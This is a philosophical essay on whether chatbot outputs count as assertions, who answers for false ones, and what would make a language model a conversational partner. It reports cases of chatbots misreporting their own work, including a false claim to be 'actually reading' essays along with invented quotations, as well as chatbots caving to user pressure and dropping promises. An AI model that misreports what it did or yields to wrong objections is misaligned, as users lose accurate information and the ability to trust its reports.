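| Truth aim: speaker's goal | Is trying to say something true | Probably no | Not always, since it may say something false under pressure | Evidence of what the model is trying to do (though the account wrongly excludes liars) |
| Truth aim: capacity | Is able to aim at truth | Doubtful | Open | Evidence that the model gives answers because they are true, and isn't just fitting text to the setting |
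| Truth aim: point or function of the practice | Takes part in a practice that exists to share truths | Doubtful | Open | Agreement about what taking part requires |
| Truth aim: function of the producer | Has something in its make-up with the function of producing truths | No for the model as a whole | Plausibly yes on some subjects | Evidence of what training kept the relevant parts of the network for |
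| Grice's intentions | Intends the hearer to believe the claim by recognising that intention | No evidence | Doubtful for ordinary answers | Evidence of such intentions, or a good case for letting implicit ones count |
| Expression of belief | Can believe or disbelieve what it says | Open, since some have belief-like states | Plausibly in part | Agreement about whether these states are beliefs |
| Stalnaker's common ground | Proposes to add the claim to what everyone in the conversation accepts | Doubtful | Open | Evidence that the model keeps track of what its user accepts |
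| Truth or knowledge rule | Is subject to the rule | Doubtful | Open | A settled view of what puts the rule in force |
| Marsili's definition | Presents the claim as true and takes on commitment to it | Doubtful | Yes if a speaker can be committed unknowingly and people may hold a chatbot responsible; otherwise doubtful | A decision on whether commitment must be intentional, or a change in how people hold chatbots responsible |
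| Butlin and Viebahn's requirements | Has a descriptive function and can be harmed by losing credibility | No, on both counts | No, because losing credibility doesn't harm it | Evidence that the system is conscious or cares about something |
| Schlangen's requirement | Is a person who can bear the consequences of a commitment | No | No | A chatbot that is a person, or a good argument that commitment requires less |

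## If the outputs are not assertions, what are they, and who answers for a false one?

A philosopher who concludes that chatbots assert nothing still has two things to explain. The first is who is responsible when a user is misled, like the user in example B, who spent an afternoon looking for an article that doesn't exist. The second is how the user in example A learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Most people would say he now knows this, but if the chatbot didn't tell him so, the philosopher has to explain what reason he had to believe it.

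### Speaking through a machine

The philosopher Philip Nickel imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. As Williams and Bayne retell the story, she says the words, but her father is responsible for them because he makes the request through her. If he had sent her to tell the shopkeeper that his cheque was in the post, that would have been a proxy assertion, which one party makes through the words of another. In 2013, Nickel proposed that machines speak in a similar way, and that the ultimate responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

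Mitchell Green and Jan Michel applied the idea in 2022 to a police department whose AI system issues fines for traffic offences. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system sends out. So a driver fined for a car she sold last year can complain to the department, and a driver who gets a correct notice has good reason to believe it.

Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, points out that someone who receives a job offer by email can no longer be confident that a person wrote it. If an offer requires a speaker's intention, the recipient should stop treating such emails as offers. Cousens would rather drop the requirement and explain an utterance's force by what it adds to the conversational score, a running record of what the parties have said and committed themselves to. The email would then be an offer whether or not a person wrote it. But a record of commitments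 has to show whose they are, and the commitment in a job offer is obviously the employer's.

It isn't at all obvious who speaks through a general-purpose chatbot. Nobody at the company that made it chose the words of the invented reference in example B, or even saw them. Williams and Bayne cite Ori Freiman's contrast with a recorded "Please mind the gap" and with a phone that reads out a text message from someone's brother, both of which convey a particular person's words. The company hasn't endorsed everything its chatbot might produce either, since such companies usually warn users that the answers may contain mistakes. The user is a good candidate when she asks for a draft letter and then sends it, but she can hardly be the speaker when the chatbot answers her own question.

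According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a language model's outputs have meaning and can be true or false because its programmers designed it to produce true sentences in reply to queries. Matthew Stone and Una Stojnić, in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think this explanation works better for older software, such as a program that turns weather data into a written forecast. Engineers decided how that program would put each kind of figure into words, but none decided that ChatGPT should refer to a particular writer's essays as "those pieces". Even if a general intention to build a truthful machine is enough to make its sentences true or false, the builder doesn't thereby assert them, just as a thermometer's manufacturer makes no claim about how warm a customer's kitchen is.

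Butlin and Viebahn raised a further difficulty for the proxy account, which applies even to the police system. Someone who reads out a lawyer's prepared statement is only a channel for it. A spokesperson who answers questions on a minister's behalf uses her own judgment, so she makes her own assertions about what the minister thinks. A chatbot is more like the spokesperson because it composes its answers, so calling it a proxy leaves open whether it can assert anything. Chirag Arora treats machines as mere channels and accepts that talking clocks and thermometers also make proxy assertions. This view is consistent, but Williams and Bayne object that it ignores everything that made chatbots seem more like speakers than thermometers are. The proxy account works best when an organisation has adopted a system's words as its own, which nobody has done in examples A and B.

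### A game of make-believe

Mallory, drawing on the philosopher Kendall Walton, argues that a chatbot's text is a prop, an object that determines what people should imagine in a game of make-believe. When children pretend that the floor is lava, for example, the carpet is a prop. An object can be a prop whatever its maker intended, so an actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience goes along with it. On Mallory's view, the chatbot's text has no literal meaning, but users imagine that a character has said it.

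Mallory's main example is ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him develop it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory replies that if she had really believed she was talking to a new form of life, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night, and that it is more charitable to compare her with a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

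People can also learn about the world by playing along. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites her hearer to imagine a boot, and he learns where Crotone is. Similarly, the user in example A imagines that a character is telling him about Canberra, and he gains knowledge because the system that produces the text is reliable. A Ouija board supports a similar game but gives the players no knowledge, because nothing connects its messages to the facts. On this account, nobody has told the user in example B anything false. She has a faulty prop and can complain to its supplier, as she might about a calculator that gets sums wrong.

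Mallory welcomes the comparison with calculators. He thinks someone who types in a sum is also playing a small game, in which the calculator answers her question. In his view, chatbots have become better props, much as computer game characters have become more lifelike since Pac-Man, but they are no closer to really speaking. Williams and Bayne find this hard to accept, because chatbots seem closer than calculators to human speakers in substance as well as in appearance.

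The evidence about truth directions and about tracking other people's beliefs supports them. Mallory could reply that a mechanical dragon isn't a dragon, however many moving parts it has. That reply works if the chatbot's internal parts only make it more convincing. But if some of them register what is true and help determine what the chatbot produces, they play part of the role that beliefs play in a human speaker, which bears on whether the speech is only pretend. Mallory can't rule this out in principle, because he limited his account to the chatbots of 2023 and allowed that later systems might have intentions.

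He also leaves out many ordinary users. He argues that people either believe they are dealing with an agent, which would be delusion on an enormous scale, or make believe that they are. But someone who looks up a capital city for a crossword may do neither. She may treat the chatbot as a reference book that accepts questions, and have no opinion about whether it is an agent. The user in example C, who asked for a story, is clearly engaging with a fiction, but the user in example A doesn't seem to be imagining anything.

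### Can something be partly an assertion?

Williams and Bayne classify advanced chatbots as proto-asserters, which have only some of the features of an asserter, or have them to a limited degree. They think toddlers are proto-asserters too. They call a toddler's first answers proto-assertions, and think these are related to assertion much as a child's two or three steps while holding her father's hand are related to walking. She isn't quite walking, but she is doing more than crawling. Chatbots have different strengths from toddlers and, for instance, follow the norms of assertion more closely, but Williams and Bayne suspect that toddlers are nearer to asserting in the full sense.

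They argue that understanding, like belief and intention, needn't be all or nothing. A toddler who shouts "dino!" at the right picture has some idea of what a dinosaur is, and a blind person can partly understand the word "red". So an objection that seems to show that chatbots lack understanding may show only that their understanding is partial.

Green and Michel doubt that it makes sense to call something a speech act "in part, or to some degree". Betting supports their doubt, since a customer can't half-place a bet, and the bookmaker either owes her winnings or doesn't. But the ability to bet can still come in degrees, because a child could learn what bets are over several years. Williams and Bayne's main claim is likewise about the capacity to assert.

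Still, knowing that the capacity to assert comes in degrees doesn't tell us whether a particular utterance is an assertion. A teenager comes to understand money gradually, but a dealer who sells her a motorbike needs to know whether the contract binds her. Similarly, if asserting something means taking on a commitment, we need to know whether the user in example B is entitled to demand that the chatbot defend the reference, and calling the output a "proto-assertion" doesn't tell us. The idea of proto-assertion fits better with the view that an assertion expresses a belief, since a sentence might well express a state that is only partly a belief.

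Nobody blames a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked where she went after a day at the park. Her father corrects her, and when he believes her, it is partly because he already knows where she might have been. It is sensible to treat a chatbot's answers the same way. But a toddler's parents answer for her in most things, and calling a chatbot a proto-asserter doesn't identify anyone who answers for it.

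### True or false sentences that nobody asserts

Borg's simpler proposal is that the outputs are meaningful sentences but not assertions. Stone and Stojnić defend the claim that the outputs are meaningful. They call meaning "a low bar" and leave open whether chatbots also assert what their sentences mean.

They appeal to slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family felidae." She loses the point because she has said something false about rats. They also describe a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say she was following his message.

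Someone could object that the contestant and the doctor did have intentions, just not the right ones, so these cases don't show that words could have meaning without any intentions behind them. Stone and Stojnić answer that when someone speaks, automatic processes select an entry from her mental dictionary, sometimes the wrong one. That entry determines which word she has used, and the word's history connects it with its meaning. They argue that a trained network selects words in a similar enough way for the same account to apply.

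Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the outputs have only "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by would read it as a sentence but would admit that the trail itself meant nothing. They think the same is true of a language model's outputs. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing in the model could determine which meaning the word has.

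That is true only of the first step. As Stone and Stojnić explain, early systems gave each word a single fixed list of numbers, but current models recalculate the numbers each time the word occurs, using the words around it. During training, "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" comes to have different numbers from "racket" near "din" and "banging". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that distinguishing two senses isn't the same as meaning one of them.

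They have a better argument. Suppose a language, English*, had the same grammar and the same texts as English but very different meanings. A model trained on texts in English* would form the same connections as one trained on English and produce the same outputs. So nothing inside a model determines what its sentences mean. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Stone and Stojnić, who rely on the history of the words as well as on what happens in the model. The written word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and nobody can tell from the letters alone which word it is.

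If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, example B isn't strictly false, because it has no content that could be false. They can still explain why example A is useful. When someone asks a chatbot which mammals can fly and reads an answer about bats, she takes it to be about the animal, because that reading is most likely to teach her something. Complaints about false outputs are harder for them to explain. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. When she asked if it was really reading them, it produced the reply "I am actually reading them—every word", and it gave her quotations that weren't in her work. It hadn't retrieved her texts. The obvious complaint is that the reply was false, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it was false only within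 a pretence, which is possible but roundabout.

Stone and Stojnić give the more natural account of what went wrong, but no one is responsible for a sentence just because it is false, or has a reason to believe it just because it is true.

### Taking someone's word and reading an instrument

A woman who wants to know whether it is raining in the next town could phone a friend there or look at an online rain gauge. If her friend tells her that it is raining, he gives her testimony, which means he tells her this so that she may believe it on his word. He takes responsibility for what he says, so she can reproach him if he is wrong. Her only reason for believing the gauge is that it is usually right in conditions like these.

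David Hume thought that people's trust in testimony rests on experience of how often witnesses are right, so on his view trusting a friend is more like trusting a gauge than it seems. Still, a friend, unlike a gauge, can be hurt when someone doesn't believe him.

The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) concludes that a model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", and describes what readers lose when a model has produced the text. They want a speaker who stakes some reputation on a claim and whom they can cross-examine, and they want to trace claims to their origin. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both got it from Eve, there is only one witness where there seem to be two. A chatbot's summary can hide the shared source, although a chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources makes some of the tracing possible.

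Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the outputs aren't testimony if they aren't assertions, and they ask whether users who mistake them for testimony lose their justification for relying on them. It seems that they don't necessarily lose it. Someone who thinks the voice of the speaking clock belongs to a live operator is mistaken, but she still has an excellent source for the time.

If a chatbot is an instrument, the user in example A can know that Canberra is the capital because the system reliably answers questions of that kind. Mallory quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who holds that an instrument is reliable if it would tend to correctly answer the questions we might ask it. Whether a chatbot meets this standard depends heavily on which questions we count. Suppose that it correctly answers 99% of 900 questions about capital cities but gives a genuine source for only 60% of 100 requests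 for references. Its overall accuracy is then 95.1%, and a user who knows only this figure will trust the references far too much.

Manufacturers print the range within which a thermometer is accurate. A chatbot's user usually has no such guide, and the tone of an answer doesn't provide one. On the instrument model, the user in example A therefore has a good reason to believe the answer only if he has some idea of what chatbots are good at, or if a chatbot's reliability is enough for knowledge even when he is unaware of it. Philosophers disagree about whether reliability alone is enough.

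Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller proposed a category in between, called quasi-testimony. It covers machine outputs designed to resemble testimony and to meet a similar standard of accuracy, such as loudspeaker announcements and the dates printed on photographs. Williams and Bayne object that the category misses what distinguishes a chatbot from a loudspeaker. But it does capture something about how users treat these outputs. A passenger who hears that her train leaves from platform 4 not only predicts that it will but also thinks the announcement ought to be right, and she blames the railway company if it isn't.

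### Who answers for a false answer?

In 2004, Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap, where people would normally hold somebody responsible but nobody is a suitable target. One of his examples is a lift that learns how people move around an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

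Löhr argues that chatbots create a different kind of gap, because a speaker's obligations are owed to particular people. If a man tells his friend that the bank is open on Sundays, he owes it to her, not to the world at large, to be right and to have good reason for saying so. If an assistant mistakenly gives a user in Amsterdam a film's start time in Hong Kong, the user seems to be owed an apology. But the assistant doesn't seem capable of being held accountable, and Löhr thinks nobody else can stand in for it. He sees two possible solutions and prefers broadening the notion of responsibility.

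The gap Löhr describes exists only if somebody has asserted something. If the assistant asserted nothing, no speaker has let the user down, and the missing apology isn't puzzling. Anyone who thinks chatbots don't assert can therefore accept all of Löhr's observations about speech and still deny that there is a gap of this kind. The user may still be entitled to compensation, but for a different reason.

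In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its website's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly after a grandmother's death, had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Another page of the website correctly stated that they couldn't apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the information accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

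Moffatt's legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate or misleading information, and that a customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. None of this requires the chatbot to have asserted anything. A company might be similarly liable for a misleading map. People also often assert falsehoods without being liable to anyone, as the woman's friend would if he were wrong about the rain. A defender of proxy assertion can say that Air Canada had put the chatbot there to speak for it, but the decision fits equally well with the view that the airline supplied a faulty instrument. The tribunal also had no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

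In a later American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, gave a journalist an account of a lawsuit that falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because it found that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact, given the company's warnings about errors and the journalist's own doubts. This test is closer to the philosophers' question, because it concerns how a reader should take the words and not just whether they caused a loss. But the two questions can have different answers, since a man who begins every piece of gossip with "I could be wrong" may protect himself in court even though he has made claims about his neighbours.

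So the company that supplied the chatbot in example B may be answerable for the invented reference if it took too little care or advertised the chatbot as a reliable guide to the literature, whether or not anyone asserted that the article exists. If the user cites the article in an essay without checking, she asserts that it exists, and her readers can hold her responsible for that claim. Stone and Stojnić mention a May 2025 White House health report that contained fake citations. Its readers could hold the people who issued it responsible for those citations without first deciding whether a chatbot can assert anything.

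## What would make a language model a conversational partner?

A traveller can learn that a train leaves at ten by reading a timetable or by asking the stationmaster, but only asking the stationmaster involves a conversation. The stationmaster is a partner in that conversation, and if he is a good one, he will also mention that the ten o'clock train doesn't stop at the traveller's town. Users learn plenty of facts from chatbots, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot is more like the stationmaster or the timetable.

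### The cooperative principle

Grice explained the stationmaster's extra help by treating conversation as something people do together. Even casual talk has some purpose, and under his cooperative principle each speaker should contribute what "the accepted purpose or direction of the talk exchange" requires at that point. More specifically, his four maxims require a speaker to give as much information as the purpose needs and not much more (quantity), avoid saying what she believes to be false or has too little evidence for (quality), stay relevant (relation), and be clear (manner). Truth is only part of what cooperation requires, since the traveller would still miss her stop if the stationmaster truthfully answered "ten o'clock" and said nothing else.

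*In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2023) proposes that developers build chatbots that follow these maxims, and adds that what the maxims require depends on the setting. A research article needs precise language and citations, a school textbook may simplify, and scientists deciding what to try next may exchange hunches. A developer therefore has to work out what a conversation is for before the maxims are much help.

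They also think chatbots are poorly suited to some kinds of speech. A chatbot that says "It's raining" when someone asks about London makes a statement that people can check against the weather. But "I'm so angry right now" expresses a state that a chatbot may be unable to have. And if a chatbot promises to help when your bicycle breaks down, the promise will fail unless the chatbot can remember it and do something about the bicycle.

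Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stay neutral about whether AI systems have minds, so they ask only that the systems behave cooperatively. Their definition of a statement does mention the speaker's belief, but their advice to developers doesn't depend on it. Mahrad Almotahari, a philosopher at Edinburgh, thinks cooperation also requires a certain attitude, and that language models lack it.

### Almotahari's argument from respect

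Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for her partner, which is a kind of respect.
2. When one party to a cooperative conversation has this respect for the other, the other owes it in return.
3. We owe language models no such respect.
4. So they have none for us, and they aren't cooperative speakers.
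5. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in successful cases, and so the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So language models can't assert anything.

Almotahari takes his notion of respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. To respect something in this sense is to be disposed to give it proper weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A boxer, for example, respects an opponent's left hook. A speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect if she gives proper weight to what her partner wants from the conversation and speaks accordingly.

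The second step rests on fairness. Suppose a man asks a lost stranger at a station whether she needs help finding something. When she starts to explain, he says he was only curious and wishes her luck. He has backed out of something he started with her. Grice was attracted to the idea that conversations resemble contracts, and Almotahari thinks anyone who benefits from a partner's consideration without returning it is "mooching".

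For the third step, he says that someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, whereas a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is responding owes it nothing.

The first step is easy to accept because Darwall's definition requires little. A bored clerk at an enquiry desk can weigh what people want to know and answer accordingly, without any warmth, so a chatbot's lack of feelings doesn't show that it lacks discursive respect. Almotahari wants to avoid a dispute about whether chatbots "deliberate", since people also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. So he asks whether anything in a model plays the same role as discursive respect, and he counts creating a debt as part of that role.

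Almotahari acknowledges that the second step has exceptions. An adult can have discursive respect for a toddler who owes her none in return. He replies that the adult is a caretaker, that the unequal division of work is fair, and that the two aren't having a Gricean conversation. But the adult is obviously able to speak cooperatively, and the fifth step requires only the ability. If being owed no respect in return doesn't count against her ability, it is unclear why it should count against a chatbot's.

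Closing the tab is a poor test of the third step. A user who leaves because she already has her answer hasn't frustrated any goal the chatbot might have had. Lying to it about the problem she wants solved would be a better test, but most people would probably say this wrongs nobody either. Some people told Almotahari they feel they should be polite to chatbots. He compares them with players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game while knowing there is no dog. The third step is plausible, at least for the models he had in mind, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

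The problem is the fourth step, which infers what language models can do from what we owe them. We might owe a party nothing because it showed us no consideration, or because nothing we do could wrong it. Almotahari suggests that discourtesy can't make today's models feel small or otherwise harm them. If so, that is enough to explain why we owe them nothing, even if they give great weight to what we want to know.

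Almotahari could answer that a disposition which creates no debt isn't discursive respect. But he also holds that discursive respect matters because it helps to explain how assertions pass on knowledge. The traveller learns about her train because the stationmaster knows the timetable and is trying to tell her what she needs. Her owing him an apology if she walked off doesn't seem to add anything to this explanation. Almotahari might say that she relies on the stationmaster's *word*, which only somebody with moral standing can give. That is reasonable, but it is a version of the view that asserting requires commitment, and it no longer depends on what users owe chatbots for their consideration.

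Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because Almotahari reserves "assertion" for speech whose function is to pass on knowledge in a joint inquiry. Toddlers don't assert in this sense, though he accepts that they do in the everyday sense. The answer in example A could be an everyday assertion too.

He also argues that models don't understand what it is for an English sentence to be true, because understanding this would require knowing how to regulate one's assertions for a partner's benefit. He compares them to a university department head who has no professional respect for his colleagues and so doesn't know how to achieve the department's aims. But a head who lacks that respect may still know what his colleagues need and not bother to provide it.

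### Which thing would be the partner?

A user who complains "You told me it was in a special issue" might be addressing the trained network, one ongoing conversation, or the character that calls itself "I".

The network is an odd candidate for a conversational partner. A post by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains that different computers may handle successive messages in the same chat while also serving other customers. Whichever computer handles the next message processes the whole history again. The post compares this to writing a script with an agency of identical writers, any of whom may supply the next line. The network also processes the user's lines the same way as the assistant's, so it has no obvious reason to identify with the assistant. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on texts describing an AI called Pangolin that answered in German. When they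 labelled the next speaker "Pangolin", the model wrote in German. It could do this by predicting what Pangolin would say, without taking itself to be Pangolin.

*A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023) describes a model that was generating lines for a character and "not responding on its own behalf". The developers made the character confident, insecure, kindly or arrogant with small changes to the hidden preface and its examples.

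Shanahan calls this role play, and stresses that a model may play a range of characters at once. In Example B, for instance, if the software produced the answer again and happened to pick different tokens, the chatbot might cite a different invented article in the same assured tone. The character needn't have had any particular article in mind.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers thinks our conversational partner is a virtual entity tied to the memory of the running conversation, and he credits it with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Having these states may not mean much, since even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, as Congdon (2025) points out in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*.

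The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any conversational partner lasts through a conversation with a language model. A computer in Vancouver may produce one reply and a computer in Virginia the next, with only a written record connecting them. A doctor who takes over a patient and reads the notes likewise doesn't become the previous doctor. The online post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that an online shopping cart also runs on many machines, yet the customer has one real cart. This shows that a virtual thing can survive a change of hardware. But a conversational partner has to keep something like a point of view, while a cart only has to keep its contents.

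In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) disagree with Birch about where the conversational partner is. They think the partner is the character, which exists in the exchange between user and model and not inside any computer. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict what it does. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, they would have no reason to agree about what Wilson wanted, because the ball does nothing that could show that either of them was wrong. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out by making the request.

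Keeling and Street acknowledge that this test attributes minds to too many things. For example, in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and the other player can predict Roberta's moves from what the queen wants. They deny that the queen has a mind, since Roberta's own wish to keep the game going explains both everything the queen does and what happens when someone steps out of the game. They think a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta, because the underlying model has no unified psychology of its own.

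The argument's weak point is its last claim. No single computer handles the whole conversation, but the network's copies share the same internal states for registering truth and tracking other people's beliefs. Those states help to predict what the character will say. If they explain the character's words better than its supposed beliefs do, the character looks more like the queen.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) combines the candidates for the conversational partner. It reports evidence that a network's internal activity falls into distinct regions that correspond to stable personas. One of its proposals is that a mind is the part of a running conversation during which a single region is active. On this view, a user could start a conversation with one partner and finish it with another, even if the window and the name stayed the same.

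A human speaker combines qualifications for being a conversational partner that, in a chatbot's case, are split among the candidates. Training gave the network whatever function it has of producing truths, the conversation contains the record of what the chatbot said, the character says "I", and the company pays damages.

### Five conditions, from weak to strong

The least demanding condition is that what a party says should depend on what is true. Grice's maxim of quality requires this, and Borg expects it of a good partner. Researchers can test for it by varying the facts and the user's wishes separately. The shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained responded to both. Ren and colleagues found that many chatbots of early 2025 gave way under pressure. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer system, never falsely claimed to have completed a task in tests by Tang and colleagues. This result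 is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of falsehood.

A second condition is responsiveness to what the other person needs to know, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's advice and Almotahari's discursive respect both involve. A natural way to test this is to have people who know different things ask the model the same question. Ackerman's game came close to this test, and the best models did very well at it when they reasoned first. Models don't always show this ability outside games. Some of the models in Kwon's study registered what a person wanted but didn't act on it by default.

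Some philosophers also require a conversational partner to stand by its claims or withdraw them for good reasons. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, describes speaking as a social activity in which people assess what others say and care how others assess what they say. In July 2024 he asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then challenged their answers. Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong. ChatGPT offered to recompute after every challenge. Piwek thought neither chatbot responded anything like a speaker who cares about what she contributes.

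ChatGPT's response is less damaging than Gemini's, because a careful accountant would also recalculate once. A speaker who gives in to every objection isn't standing by their claims. Some of this problem remains in 2026. In the study by Wei and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol was far more likely to drop a promise to Alice if an unauthorised colleague had cancelled it than if nobody had. A fuller test would challenge right and wrong answers equally firmly, and check whether the system changes its answer only when the objection is good.

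Leighton thinks passing such a test would show only sensitivity to norms. A responsible speaker also treats the claim as her own, so it limits what she may later say to other people. Leighton adds that a memory feature wouldn't be enough, because a system can retrieve an earlier statement without treating it as binding. That is right, but the more regularly a system retrieved its claims, corrected them and warned the people it had misled, the harder it would be to say how this differed from treating them as binding.

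This leads to a fourth condition, that the partner remain the same party over time. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that trust is based on consistency, which includes having stable preferences, keeping promises and following through. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures part of this consistency by tracking how a chatbot's usual character drifts in long conversations, using 20 imaginary users with 20 topics each. Today's chatbots have a recognisable character within a conversation, but what they keep between conversations depends on whether the company stores notes.

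Caring about the outcome is the most demanding condition. Almotahari, Piwek, and Butlin and Viebahn all require something like it, and Almotahari recalls John Haugeland's remark that "computers don't give a damn". It is hard to say what observation would show that a chatbot cares. Its apologies may not help. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz point out that a user who merely pretends that a chatbot has asserted something can still learn about Canberra, but if she pretends that it has apologised, she learns only what she has imagined about the chatbot. They allow that apologies would carry information if a chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, but this would be better evidence that it keeps track of its mistakes than that it minds them. There is no good evidence that the chatbots of 2026 care about anything.

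### Children, liars, bullshitters and spokespeople

Human speakers don't all meet these conditions, and the ones who fall short are still people we talk to.

| Condition | Toddler | Habitual liar | Bullshitter | Spokesperson | Chatbot of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to truth | In part | Yes, in order to avoid it | Hardly | Yes, within her instructions | Often, less so under pressure |
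| Responds to what the hearer needs to know | Rarely | Yes, in order to exploit it | Only if it helps him | When it suits her employer | Often, with lapses |
| Stands by or withdraws claims | Rarely | Defends them, withdraws only when caught | Carelessly | Yes, for her employer | Within a conversation, but gives in too easily |
| Is one continuing party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and her office outlasts her | Disputed |
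| Cares about the outcome | Yes | Yes, for himself | Yes, for himself | Usually | No good evidence |

The toddler does well on the conditions that are hardest for chatbots and badly on some that are easier for them. So the list runs from easy to hard for a machine, and a speaker can meet a later condition without meeting the earlier ones. Almotahari says that adults manage toddlers rather than cooperate with them. But a father who asks his daughter about the zoo is talking *to* her. Even if he mostly keeps the conversation going himself, she is a party to it, though not yet an equal one.

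Liars and bullshitters are also parties to a conversation, which is why people resent them. The buyer who learns about the lorries still regards the estate agent as a conversational partner, though a bad one.

The spokesperson is also a party to the conversation, since she does more than relay the minister's words. Her case helps with Birch's worry too. If the minister replaces her, journalists can hold her successor to what she said last week, because the office keeps a record and treats it as binding. A series of computers could inherit claims in the same way, but somebody has to treat the record as binding, and at present that is usually left to the user.

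So a party to a conversation doesn't have to be trying to say what is true. The liar isn't trying to, and the agent doesn't care about the truth. Two people can also talk for an hour about whose turn it is to cook and hardly state a fact. But a partner in exchanging information does seem to need some ability to respond to the truth, which even the toddler has to a small degree. Without it, someone couldn't tell a good objection from a bad one or notice that a question had been answered.

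Responding to the truth isn't enough to make something a conversational partner either, since a rain gauge does that. Habermas's theory offers one explanation of what is missing. As Monti presents it, competent speakers claim that what they say is sincere and socially appropriate as well as true, and their listeners can challenge them on any of these points. Greater accuracy wouldn't supply what is missing. A chatbot could answer every factual question correctly, yet take no account of why anyone was asking and abandon its answer as soon as someone objected. It would meet the truth condition better than any stationmaster, but it would be more like a timetable than a conversational partner.
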